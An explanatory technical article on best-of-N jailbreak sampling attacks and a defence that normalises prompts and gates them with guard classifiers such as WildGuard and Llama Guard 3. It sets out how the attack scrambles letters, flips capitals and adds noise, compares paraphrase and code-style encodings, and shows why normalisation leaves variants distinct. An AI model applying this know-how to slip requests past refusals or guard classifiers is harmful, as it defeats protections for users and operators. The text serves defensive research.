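# Input canonicalisation and classifier gating against jailbreak sampling attacks

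## Sampling attacks, classifier gates and the case for normalising first

Input canonicalisation with classifier gating defends chat models against people who send one harmful request many times, altering it slightly each time, until the model answers. The operator converts every incoming prompt to a standard spelling (canonicalisation, also called normalisation), passes the result to a second model that labels text harmful or harmless, and refuses whatever that model flags. Both components are available off the shelf, and together they seem to remove the advantage of repeated tries, which is the one thing this kind of attacker relies on.

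### Jailbreaks and the people who attempt them

Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with things like malware or weapons, and often put further checks around the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get past those measures. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies of prompt security, counts a prompt as a jailbreak whether or not it succeeds. This definition suits the subject here because most prompts fail in a sampling attack, which submits a request over and over and needs only one success. The target is the model that answers the requests and that the defence protects.

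What an attacker can do depends heavily on how much they can see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can calculate which change to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer. Gray-box access provides some signals beyond the reply, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its words. A black-box attacker can only submit prompts and read replies, which is all a sampling attack requires. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose measurements bear most directly on this defence, assumes an attacker who knows nothing of the model's internals but may submit the same request up to N times. If a classifier stands in front of the model, the attacker sees only the refusal it returns when it fires, not how it works.

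Researchers usually compare attacks and defences using the fixed list of harmful requests in *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). It contains 510 requests, called behaviours, written by hand from a summary of four AI companies' usage policies. Two hundred are "standard" behaviours, short requests that stand on their own. Another hundred ask for copyrighted text, a hundred come with a passage of context, and 110 come with an image. The subjects include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, drugs, misinformation, harassment and copyright violation. *HarmBench* sets aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and forbids tuning attacks or defences on the test set.

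Studies of sampling attacks use subsets of this list. Zhang and colleagues used 100 behaviours, and *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) used the 159 standard behaviours in the test set. Under repeated sampling, a behaviour counts as broken if any attempt gets a harmful answer.

Best-of-N, which Hughes and colleagues introduced, is the standard sampling attack. A program takes a behaviour and randomly alters its text by scrambling letters, changing capitalisation and adding noise to characters. These alterations are mild enough to leave the request intelligible. The program sends the altered text to the target, and another model judges whether the reply is harmful. Each prompt and its reply count as one draw. The program repeats this with fresh alterations until it gets a harmful reply or reaches N draws. It does not use failed draws to guide later ones, yet with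 up to 10,000 draws it got harmful replies for 78% of the behaviours on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, compared with 0.6% when each request was sent once in plain words.

### Ready-made harmfulness classifiers

Many operators already run guard models, which seem to be a defence against sampling attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a guard model as a classifier whose only job is to decide whether a piece of content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. A "ready-made" guard model is one that the operator downloads and uses without further training. Most guard models are language models retrained to produce a verdict instead of conversation. Two of them, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, recur in the research on sampling attacks.

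WildGuard (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. It is built on Mistral-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. It takes a user's prompt and the model's response as input and outputs three yes-or-no labels for whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. To screen prompts before the target model responds, an operator leaves the response blank and uses only the first label.

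The training set holds 86,759 items, some of them bare prompts and the rest prompts with responses. Its harmful material covers 13 kinds of risk under the headings of privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. Its share of disguised requests sets it apart from the training data of earlier guards. Rao and colleagues collected jailbreak tactics from logs of real conversations and applied between two and seven at a time to requests they had already generated, both harmful and harmless, so the classifier could not learn that a disguise by itself means harm. On their own test set, WildGuard had an F1 score of 91.7 on plain prompts and 85.5 on disguised ones, compared with 85.6 and 46.1 for Llama Guard 2, an earlier open guard. F1 runs to 100 and falls both when a classifier misses harmful prompts and when it flags harmless ones. The test labels are somewhat uncertain, because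 the three people who judged each item agreed only moderately on whether a prompt was harmful (Fleiss' kappa was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). Ai2 lists English as WildGuard's only language.

The main version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a language model with eight billion parameters. According to its model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, it generates its verdict as text, either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the categories violated. It can classify a prompt alone or a response. Thirteen of the 14 categories follow a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons, with headings such as violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, hate, privacy and elections, and Meta added one for abuse of code-running tools. Nearly all the definitions describe responses ("Responses that contain…"), so the model applies a standard written for responses even when it screens a prompt. To get a score,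 an operator can take the probability of the first word of the verdict and set a threshold on it.

To train Llama Guard 3, Meta had its Llama models respond to prompts from a public dataset, then added human and synthetic examples to cover eight languages and tool use. On Meta's internal English test, the classifier caught 94.3% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless ones. In the model card, Meta warns against using such figures to rank guard models, since each maker trains and tests to its own policy. It also acknowledges that Llama Guard 3 may be open to adversarial attack because it is a language model.

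Both classifiers date from 2024, and many newer ones had appeared by late 2026. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, released Qwen3Guard, whose verdicts on prompts and responses include a risk level. The guards listed in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, include two from 2026 that explain their judgments, Octopus and YuFeng-XGuard. YuFeng-XGuard was trained on 2.8 million samples, more than thirty times as many as WildGuard.

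Other recent guards apply a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language, rather than a fixed list of harms. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model that reasons about the policy before it answers, which takes time. Mistral announced Shieldstral, which has three billion parameters and skips the reasoning, in August in *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). The accompanying paper, *Shieldstral* (2026), reports an F1 of 91.3 on a test of adapting to new policies, against 94.1 for the 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's model. PolicyLM, a guard of the same type with 1.7 billion parameters, followed in October. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) describe it as fast enough for live chat.

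Many people still use the older pair. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) reports download counts from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as of July 2026, of 5.31 million for Llama Guard 3 and 937,000 for WildGuard, against 446,000 for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Zhang and colleagues also ran their tests with the older pair, so their results are for widely used classifiers, though not the best ones available.

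### Gates and transforms

Zhang and colleagues divide defences against best-of-N into gates and transforms. A gate screens a suspicious prompt and either blocks it or passes it to the target. A transform rewrites the prompt, and the target responds to the rewritten version. Their main example of a transform is SAGE, which wraps the user's request in an instruction telling the target to assess the request before responding. SAGE has no separate component that can block a request, so every refusal has to come from the target.

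A normaliser on its own is also a transform, since it tidies the prompt and the target answers the tidied version. Combined with a classifier, it forms a gate. The normaliser converts the prompt to a standard form by removing differences of letter case, spacing and character encoding. The classifier then reads that form, before any response exists, and returns a verdict. If the verdict is "harmful", the user gets a fixed refusal message and the target never runs. If it is "harmless", the prompt goes to the target, which may still decline. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the gate also blocks the prompt if the classifier returns something unreadable.

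This arrangement requires no access to the target's weights and no retraining, which is why, according to Zhang and colleagues, hosted services for open-weight models use input-side defences in practice. Blocking a request early also saves the computation needed to generate an answer. However, the guard slightly delays every request and refuses some harmless ones. It also cannot check what the target writes in response, which *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives as the reason for building a guard that reads the response as it is generated.

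### The three premises

A classifier that works well on a single prompt can still give poor protection against a hundred. Suppose it misses one in fifty altered versions of a harmful request. If the misses are independent, an attacker who sends a hundred altered versions will get at least one past it about 87% of the time, without needing any skill. Normalising the input first is supposed to prevent this, and the argument for it rests on three premises.

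1. Normalisation reduces the attacker's many variants of a request to one form, or at most a few.
2. The classifier recognises that form as harmful.
3. One form gets one verdict, so further attempts gain nothing.

If all three hold, protection does not depend on the number of attempts. The ten-thousandth draw meets the same refusal as the first.

The first premise depends on how best-of-N changes a request. The published attack alters spelling and letter case but leaves the request legible, so the original wording is in some sense still recoverable. Standard forms exist to make texts that differ only in these ways identical.

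Ordinary benchmarks provide evidence for the second premise. Rao and colleagues tested WildGuard on unaltered HarmBench prompts, and it scored an F1 of 98.9. Unaltered prompts are close to the best case for a defender, and under the first premise, normalisation removes the attacker's noise and leaves more or less the plain request. The classifier would then only need to handle English rather than scrambled text.

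The third premise is that a classifier's verdict can be made to depend only on the text. A chat model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, but a guard model can run with the randomness switched off. Artificial Analysis ran the guards in its comparison this way wherever the settings allowed it. Let c(x) be the normalised form of a prompt x, and let g be the classifier's verdict. If the prompts x₁ to x_N all normalise to the same form s, then g(c(x₁)), …, g(c(x_N)) all equal g(s), so the attacker gets only one decision from N attempts.

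Without the second premise, the other two establish only that the gate is consistent, not that it is correct. If the classifier takes s for harmless, it passes every variant, and any remaining protection depends on the target refusing each draw. Adding the second premise gives the defender a guarantee whose strength can be measured with a standard test, which is unusual in this field. The share of behaviours at risk is the share of plain requests the classifier misses, and further attempts do not increase it.

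Zhang and colleagues built this defence to attack it. They call it a "steelman", meaning the strongest simple defence against best-of-N they could think of, and state that it is their own construction and not a published system. They made one version with WildGuard and one with Llama Guard 3. They also ran the normaliser without a classifier, and Llama Guard 3 without the normaliser.

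## How sampling attacks work and how their success is counted

Whether normalisation can reduce an attacker's variants to one form depends on how the variants differ. On every draw, the best-of-N program written by Hughes and colleagues shuffles the inner letters of longer words, switches letters between upper and lower case, and replaces a few characters with their neighbours in ASCII, the standard numbering of keyboard characters. The replacements affect far fewer characters than the other two changes because they harm legibility the most.

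### What the attack achieved

In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o classified the replies, and people then reviewed every reply it had flagged as harmful. A reply counted as a success if it gave the user information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete. This is a fairly lenient standard, though the team describes most of the successes as comprehensive.

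With up to 10,000 draws per request, the attack succeeded on at least half of the requests for each of the eight models in the main text experiment. The success rate was 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89% on GPT-4o and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models of 2024. Gemini had given no harmful answers when the team sent each request once in plain words. A hundred draws were enough for 41% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where a run of that size cost $9. Special training against jailbreaks gave only partial protection. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests to a version of Llama 3 with "circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful, compared with 94% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. The version of the paper that Hughes and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 adds o1, an early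 reasoning model from OpenAI, to the models the attack works on.

Results for best-of-N on the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from related attacks. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, applied six fixed disguises, including ciphers and role-play, to 7,826 harmful requests. They produced a harmful answer in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. A search in which another model rewrites the prompt in response to the target's replies succeeded on between 5% and 9% of requests, depending on the Claude model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that random search found no "universal" jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works more than 75% of the time in at least one area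 of misuse. Best-of-N needs only one success on the request at hand, so a model could do well on both tests and still give a harmful answer to someone who tries one request thousands of times.

### Where the variation comes from

Two draws on the same request can end differently because the prompt changed or because the target responded to the same prompt with different words. The second kind of variation depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the target chooses its words. At temperature 0, the target always chooses the most likely word. Hughes and colleagues ran their main experiments at temperature 1, so both kinds of variation affected the results, and then tried to separate them.

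In one control, they sent each plain, unaltered request 500 times at temperature 1. This broke some requests, but altering them worked better. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered draws broke 24% of requests, about three and a half times as many as 500 plain ones, and on the other leading models the advantage was between 3.5-fold and 22-fold. At temperature 0, resending the plain requests achieved almost nothing. They also ran the full attack, with its alterations, at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness in the target's responses. Coverage fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. So on most of these models, most of the variation came from the altered text.

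Altered prompts that had worked once often failed when reused. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had produced a harmful answer and sent each one 100 more times, unchanged. The prompts worked again only about 30% of the time for text, and about 20% across text, images and audio (the attack also works on pictures and recordings of a request). At temperature 0, some prompts worked almost every time and the rest almost never did.

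An alteration therefore raises the chance of a harmful answer, but a refusal is still more likely. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text prompts that had worked once worked again 46% of the time, while the plain requests had succeeded 0.6% of the time. Some of the original successes also depended on chance in the model's reply. An operator who replays a suspicious prompt from the logs to see whether it is dangerous will usually get a refusal, even if the prompt did real harm the first time. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) reports that the success rates of other attacks also dropped, by up to 30 percentage points, when a prompt had to work more than once.

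How much an attacker gains from resending alone depends on the target. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and had Qwen3, another language model, judge the replies against a published rubric. Qwen3 counted none of the replies as harmful when each request was sent once. When each was sent 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in a popular program for running such models, half of the requests produced at least one reply that Qwen3 counted as harmful. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) added repeated sampling of the target's replies to attacks that optimise the prompt, which raised the attacks' success rates by up to 37%.

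Zhang and colleagues ran the same control on Llama-3.1-8B, the target in most of their gate tests. With no defence in place, resending the plain request 100 times broke 52 of 100 behaviours. If a normaliser undid every alteration, the target would still receive the plain request each time and would answer about half of the behaviours within 100 attempts. Any further protection has to come from the classifier.

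### Counting success over many draws

Jailbreak studies report two different quantities, and both are often called "attack success rate". Per-draw success is the share of attempts that yield a harmful answer. Coverage is the share of behaviours elicited at least once within a stated number of draws. Hughes and colleagues' 78% is coverage at 10,000 draws, whereas the 0.17% in Franco's study is per-draw success.

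The share of draws that succeed does not determine coverage, the share of behaviours that break at least once. Suppose an experimenter tries 100 behaviours 100 times each and 1% of all the draws succeed. If every success belongs to a single behaviour that always breaks, coverage is 1%. A behaviour with an independent chance p of breaking on each draw breaks within N draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so if every behaviour has a 1% chance per draw, coverage is about 63%.

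In a real experiment nobody knows p. What the experimenter has is M stored draws for a behaviour, k of which succeeded, and the question is how an attacker with only N draws would have fared. Zhang and colleagues answer it exactly. Write C(M, N) for the number of ways to choose N draws out of M. Of these selections, C(M − k, N) contain nothing but failures. The probability that a random selection of N draws contains at least one success is therefore

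1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

and the average of this value over all behaviours is the coverage at N draws. Where a behaviour has fewer than N failures on record, every selection must include a success and the value is 1.

If a behaviour broke on 3 of 100 stored draws and an attacker makes 10 draws, then M = 100, k = 3 and N = 10. The chance that all 10 fail is C(97, 10) / C(100, 10) = (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98), or about 0.727, so the attacker succeeds about 27% of the time. The per-draw success rate for the same behaviour is only 3%. The attacker's chance rises to 88% with 50 draws and to 100% with all 100, because the selection then includes every stored draw. Coverage at N = M is therefore the share of behaviours with at least one success.

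A common shortcut puts k/M in place of p in the formula for independent draws. For this behaviour it gives 26% at 10 draws, which is close to the exact figure, but 78% at 50, which is too low. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the exact formula to a 2021 paper on models that write code, where the equivalent question is whether any of N programs passes its tests. The exact formula cannot go beyond the M draws on record, and it describes an attacker's chances only if those draws were separate attempts.

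Zhang and colleagues also report the average number of draws an attacker needs to get a first success. If the stored draws are taken in random order, this is (M + 1) / (k + 1). For the behaviour above, that is 101/4, or about 25 draws.

The distinction also limits what the figures for 2026 models show, because a tiny per-draw rate is compatible with both strong protection against a patient attacker and almost none. Suppose an attacker could resend Franco's disguised prompts to Claude Opus 4.8, with each resend succeeding independently at the same average rate of 0.17%. A hundred draws would then break about 16% of requests if all were equally vulnerable, and fewer if successes clustered on a few weak ones. Ten thousand draws could break anything up to nearly all of them, depending on that clustering.

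### How coverage grows with the number of draws

Since 10,000 draws per request are slow and costly, it would help to predict coverage from a shorter run. Hughes and colleagues found that a simple curve fits most of their results:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here ASR, the attack success rate, is the coverage after N draws. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve to each model, and b sets how fast coverage grows. When ASR is near 1, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, the share of requests still unbroken. Under the law, this share then shrinks by a constant factor each time N grows tenfold.

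Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures of 41% at 100 draws and 78% at 10,000 imply that b is about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in draws therefore cuts −log(ASR) nearly in half, which puts coverage at 1,000 draws near 62%. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 draws on each model and, for text, used it to forecast coverage at 10,000. The forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually did best.

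A single request does not follow this power-law curve. If its chance of breaking is p on every draw, its chance of surviving N draws is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power of N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the power law to averaging over requests. Requests with a fair chance of breaking tend to break early, leaving those with very small chances. If the benchmark has enough of these, the average chance of survival falls as a power of N even though each request's own chance falls exponentially.

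Zhang and colleagues' data clearly show that the chance of success per draw varies between behaviours. With character noise and no defence, 11.3% of draws on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded. If every behaviour had shared that chance, 10 draws would have broken 70% of them and 100 draws practically all, but the measured figures were 50% and 89%. Part of this variation comes from the requests themselves. Hughes and colleagues ranked their requests by how many draws each took to break, and the rankings agreed well for most pairs of models, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.8.

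Feng and colleagues turn this account into a forecasting method. They assume that the per-draw chances of the requests in a benchmark follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, coverage is then approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. The parameter α describes how the requests are distributed near zero. A small α means many requests with almost no chance of breaking, and hence slow progress at large N. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, an average draw succeeds 9% of the time, and the formula gives coverage of 73% at 100 draws and 89% at 1,000. When coverage is high the formula turns into Hughes and colleagues' law, with α in the role of b.

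To apply it, Feng and colleagues estimate α from a small number n of draws per request, then predict the unbroken share at N draws by multiplying the unbroken share at n by (n/N)^α. They tested this on three attacks against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with two judges. From 100 draws per request, they predicted coverage at 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the shortcut that treats k/M as the true chance.

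Their measurements also show why a single-attempt test can rank attacks wrongly. On GPT-4.1-mini, character noise succeeded less often on the first draw than prompts from ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreaks, but had overtaken them by 15 draws. At 1,000 draws, character noise had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that there is a fixed power law. The paper borrows a "trap model" from the physics of glasses, in which a particle escapes from a hollow when a random kick carries it over the edge. Each request has a barrier α (a different quantity from Feng and colleagues' α), and each alteration adds a random barrier η. The chance of a harmful reply at temperature T is e^(−α − η/T), up to a maximum of 1. In this model the per-draw chances across requests follow roughly a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely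 small values than a Beta distribution. The exponent should therefore rise slowly as N grows, and attacks should break the last remaining requests sooner than a power law predicts.

To test this, Biroli fitted the trap model on runs of 100 alterations per request and compared its predictions with separate runs of 10,000. The measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two draws to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 draws, with no sign of levelling off. The trap model's predictions of the unbroken share beyond the fitted range were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two open Qwen models, compared with factors of about 1.7 and 2 for the Beta fit.

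Some reports find that the power law eventually gives way to an exponential. Biroli attributes this change to the limited number of requests in a benchmark, 400 in these runs. Once nearly all have broken, the average depends on the single hardest request, whose chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The change came earlier in smaller subsets of the benchmark, as expected if it depends on the number of requests rather than a property of the target.

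The evidence comes from open models with at most nine billion parameters, and most of the runs added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker cannot do. But Biroli found the same structure with spelling noise, and the predictions held under a stricter judge. Hughes and colleagues' results also give Biroli some support, since their forecasts were too low where coverage ended highest, and their curve for GPT-4o bent slightly in the direction Biroli predicts. If Biroli is right, an operator who fits a power law to a short run will underestimate how well a long run would succeed.

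Neither account necessarily holds for a defended system. Zhang and colleagues took a Beta model adjusted to allow for behaviours that never break, and fitted it to results from a code-style attack against SAGE, the defence that has the target assess each request first. The model did not reproduce even the data it was fitted to. For Llama-3.1-8B, it gave 55% coverage at 100 draws, whereas they had measured 67%. Some behaviours broke on nearly every draw and many others only rarely, and a single Beta curve cannot fit this pattern. They therefore drew no conclusions beyond 100 draws, and their results for the gate also stop at 100.

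### The three attacks in the gate tests

The best-of-N loop works with any source of variation, though the published version uses noise in the spelling. Hughes and colleagues also combined the loop with other techniques. When they placed a long series of example dialogues before each request, the number of draws needed to break 74% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

Zhang and colleagues treat an attack as a combination of an encoding (the form in which the request reaches the target) and a search that repeats until an attempt succeeds. They kept the search at 100 draws for each of their 100 behaviours and varied the encoding.

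The character-noise attack reproduces the published best-of-N attack and yields 100 distinct prompts for every behaviour. In the paraphrase attack, a separate language model rewords the request afresh for each draw, keeping its meaning and using clean spelling. This yields a median of 100 distinct prompts per behaviour, with a minimum of 88. The code-style attack, a variant of the published CodeAttack method, uses a fixed template to present the request as a programming task. Each behaviour therefore has exactly one prompt, which the attacker sends 100 times, and only the target's reply, sampled at temperature 1, varies between draws.

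The table gives the number of behaviours each attack broke on Llama-3.1-8B with no defence, along with a control that resends the plain request.

| Attack | What changes between draws | Distinct prompts per behaviour | Behaviours broken, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, resent | The target's reply | 1 | 52 |
| Character noise | Spelling and capitals, and the reply | 100 | 89 |
| Paraphrase | Wording, and the reply | About 100 | 69 |
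| Code-style encoding, resent | The target's reply | 1 | 95 |

Character noise and the code-style encoding look almost equally strong here, but the code-style encoding usually succeeds in fewer draws. About half of code-style draws succeeded, compared with 11% of draws with character noise. For a typical behaviour that could be broken, the first success came after about 2 draws with the code-style encoding and about 13 with character noise. After 10 draws, the code-style encoding had broken 88% of behaviours and character noise 50%, but most of that gap had closed by the hundredth draw.

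Paraphrase is the weakest of the three on an undefended target, although it sends about as many distinct prompts as character noise. This may be because a clean paraphrase still resembles the ordinary harmful requests that the target was trained to refuse, but Zhang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The ranking also depends partly on the target model. On Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, character noise broke 62 behaviours and the code-style attack broke 97. On Qwen2.5-7B the two were close again, at 92 and 96.

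The number of distinct prompts matters for a gate in a way it does not for an undefended target. In a hundred attempts, a classifier that receives only the incoming text classifies a hundred different texts under character noise and about as many under paraphrase, unless the normaliser merges them first. The code-style attack sends it the same text all hundred times.

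## What normalisation removes and what it leaves

The defence's first premise is that normalisation reduces an attacker's many variants of a request to one form, or at most a few. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the published best-of-N attack, and their normaliser merged none of the variants. The normaliser worked as designed, but it removes only differences in capitals, spacing and character encoding, and most of the attack's variation is in the order of letters within words.

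### Equivalent texts and standard forms

A canonicaliser, c, relies on an equivalence relation, which sorts all possible texts into classes so that each text belongs to exactly one. It maps every text in a class to the same representative member, called the standard form. Applying c again changes nothing, because a representative is its own standard form. Two texts x and y have the same standard form, c(x) = c(y), exactly when they belong to the same class, so an alteration produces a new prompt after canonicalisation only if it moves the text into another class.

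Unicode, the standard that gives a number (a code point) to each character a computer can display, defines two kinds of equivalence. *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026), a paper on software for scoring automatic transcriptions, explains both. Canonical equivalence covers different codings of the same character. For example, "Å" can be one code point or two, a plain "A" followed by a ring that the computer draws on top. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that may differ in look and even in meaning, such as an ordinary "T" and the Gothic "T" that mathematicians use as a symbol.

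Each relation has two standard forms, one that splits characters into their parts and one that rejoins the parts. NFKC is the joined form for compatibility equivalence. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms*, a program can tell whether two texts are equivalent by putting both into the same normalisation form and comparing the results. Moe and Roald recommend the milder canonical form, NFC, for most research because it doesn't change how the text looks. A defender wants to merge as many disguises as possible and so has reason to choose NFKC.

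### The four steps

Zhang and colleagues' normaliser starts with NFKC and then applies three further steps.

| Step | Merges | Leaves apart |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC | Full-width, ornamental and mathematical versions of a letter with the plain letter | Capital and small letters; look-alike letters from different alphabets |
| Removal of control and zero-width characters | Texts that differ only in characters with no visible width | Texts that differ in any visible character |
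| Case folding | "ARTICLE", "Article" and "article" | Different spellings |
| Whitespace collapse | One space and a run of several | "article" and "art icle" |

NFKC does not merge look-alike letters. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most typefaces but are different letters with different code points, and Moe and Roald note that no normalisation form maps such pairs to the same code point. To merge them, a normaliser must also apply a list of "confusable" characters, such as those the Unicode Consortium publishes separately. Zhang and colleagues' normaliser does not do this.

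This gap does not affect best-of-N as published, because the attack uses the ordinary characters of an English keyboard, which NFKC leaves unchanged. The attack also does not add invisible characters or pad the text with spaces, so case folding is the only one of the four steps that has much effect. It reverses the random capitalisation, but the normaliser does not put scrambled letters back in order or restore letters that the attack has replaced.

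### The collapse rate

The first premise can be checked without running an attack, by counting prompts. Zhang and colleagues define the collapse rate of a normaliser on a set of prompts as

1 − (distinct prompts after normalisation) / (distinct prompts before)

After normalisation, the 100 distinct best-of-N prompts stored for each behaviour were all still distinct, a collapse rate of 0%.

Case folding removes the random capitalisation that Best-of-N adds to a word but not the scrambling. The word "article" has seven letters, each of which can be a capital or a small letter, so there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to capitalise it. Best-of-N shuffles only the five inner letters, which are all different and can stand in 5! = 120 orders. Together that makes 128 × 120 = 15,360 spellings, which case folding reduces to 120. Zhang and colleagues give three scrambled examples from their own prompts, "ARLtCie",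 "aCLItRd" and "alRtiCe", which case folding turns into "arltcie", "aclitrd" and "alrtice", still three different strings. In the second, the attack has also replaced the final "e" with "d".

Case folding has a collapse rate of 99.2% over all 15,360 spellings, but an attacker sends only a hundred of them, so the rate in practice depends on how often two of those hundred share a letter order. The figures below assume that every order is equally likely. If the whole request were the word "article", a hundred draws would contain about 120 × (1 − (119/120)¹⁰⁰) ≈ 68 distinct orders, for a collapse rate of roughly 32%. Two such words have 120² = 14,400 combinations, and a hundred draws would contain more than 99 distinct ones on average. Three words have 1.7 million, and the chance of even one repeat is about 0.3%. Most real requests contain several long words, so a normaliser can merge over 99%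 of the possible spellings and still merge none of the prompts an attacker sends.

The collapse rate is easier to interpret next to the raw counts. With 100 prompts, the maximum is 99%, when only one form is left. The code-style attack also has a collapse rate of 0%, but only because it sends one prompt per behaviour, so there is nothing to merge.

A normaliser could deal with scrambling by putting the inner letters of every word in alphabetical order, which would turn all 120 versions of "article" into "acilrte". But this would also merge "form" with "from", "trial" with "trail" and "casual" with "causal". The output would not be English, so each string would have to be turned back into a word with a dictionary before a ready-made classifier could process it, and for pairs like these the choice of word would be a guess. The method would also fail if a letter had been replaced, like the "d"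 in "aCLItRd". A spelling corrector or a language model could use the surrounding words to choose more accurately, but similar inputs could then come out as different sentences, so a single form would no longer be guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues state that their normaliser does no unscrambling, so their 0% does not measure how well such methods would work.

### Normalising without a classifier

Zhang and colleagues also ran the normaliser on its own in front of Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares the character-noise attack with and without it.

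| | No defence | Normaliser only |
|---|---|---|
| Draws that succeeded | 11.32% | 14.98% |
| Behaviours broken within 10 draws | 49.6% | 55.9% |
| Behaviours broken within 100 draws | 89% | 89% |
| Draws to first success (median behaviour) | 12.6 | 10.1 |

The normaliser prevented no jailbreaks over 100 draws, and single draws succeeded about a third more often with it. Zhang and colleagues had predicted no effect. They attribute the increase to the attack's noise making a request harder to read for the target as well as for a classifier, so that removing some of the noise gives the target a clearer instruction. They mention both the random capitals and the ASCII noise, but none of the four steps can restore a replaced letter, so the gain in clarity must come almost entirely from the capitals. By 100 draws the difference has disappeared, because the attack has already succeeded on nearly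 every behaviour it can elicit.

Normalising fails to stop the attack, but it is less certain that it helps the attacker. The 95% intervals for the two per-draw success rates overlap, running from 8.5% to 14.5% without the normaliser and from 11.6% to 18.6% with it. The direction of the change also depends on the judge. The figures in the table come from gpt-5-mini, an OpenAI model that applied HarmBench's criteria for whether a reply carries out the request. When WildGuard labelled the same replies, per-draw success fell from 22.40% to 18.99% with the normaliser and coverage fell from 100% to 96%, so the attack still broke nearly every behaviour, as it did under gpt-5-mini. Zhang and colleagues have good reason to prefer gpt-5-mini, since WildGuard also flags replies that merely repeat a harmful request, but the reversal still makes the increase weak evidence that normalising helps the attacker.

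Normalisation had little effect on the code-style attack, which broke 97 behaviours instead of 95, with per-draw success down from 49.95% to 47.84%.

A normaliser that undid every alteration would have cut coverage to about 52%, the figure for resending the plain request. The scrambling and noise that remained after normalisation raised the attacker's coverage from there to 89%.

### Stronger normalisers

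Other normalisers undo more kinds of disguise. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a small safety classifier for Polish from the company Billennium. Its normaliser converts Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters, removes spaces inserted between the letters of a word, shortens runs of repeated characters and turns digits used as letters back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

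The normaliser was tested on 520 adversarial Polish prompts under six disguises. On the undisguised prompts, the classifier's F1, averaged over its five categories of harm, was 0.496 on a scale from 0 to 1. The disguises lowered this to 0.405 on average, and the normaliser brought it back to 0.473. Normalisation also reduced the share of labels that differed from those for the undisguised text from 8.7% to 3.0%, and to zero for look-alike letters. It worked least well when several disguises were combined, where 7.8% of labels still differed. That case is the most like best-of-N, which applies all its alterations at once.

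Górski and colleagues describe their test as a "partly closed loop" because they generated the disguises themselves, wrote the normaliser to reverse them, and used three of the six to train the classifier. They think the test shows that the defence works against disguises they can produce, but not how well it would work against someone who adapts to it.

Detectors of AI-written text, which estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a document, provide further evidence because people try to evade them with some of the same character disguises. These detectors classify authorship rather than harm, so an operator of a safety gate can learn only a little from their accuracy. But the evidence on how fully a normaliser can restore the original text applies to any classifier.

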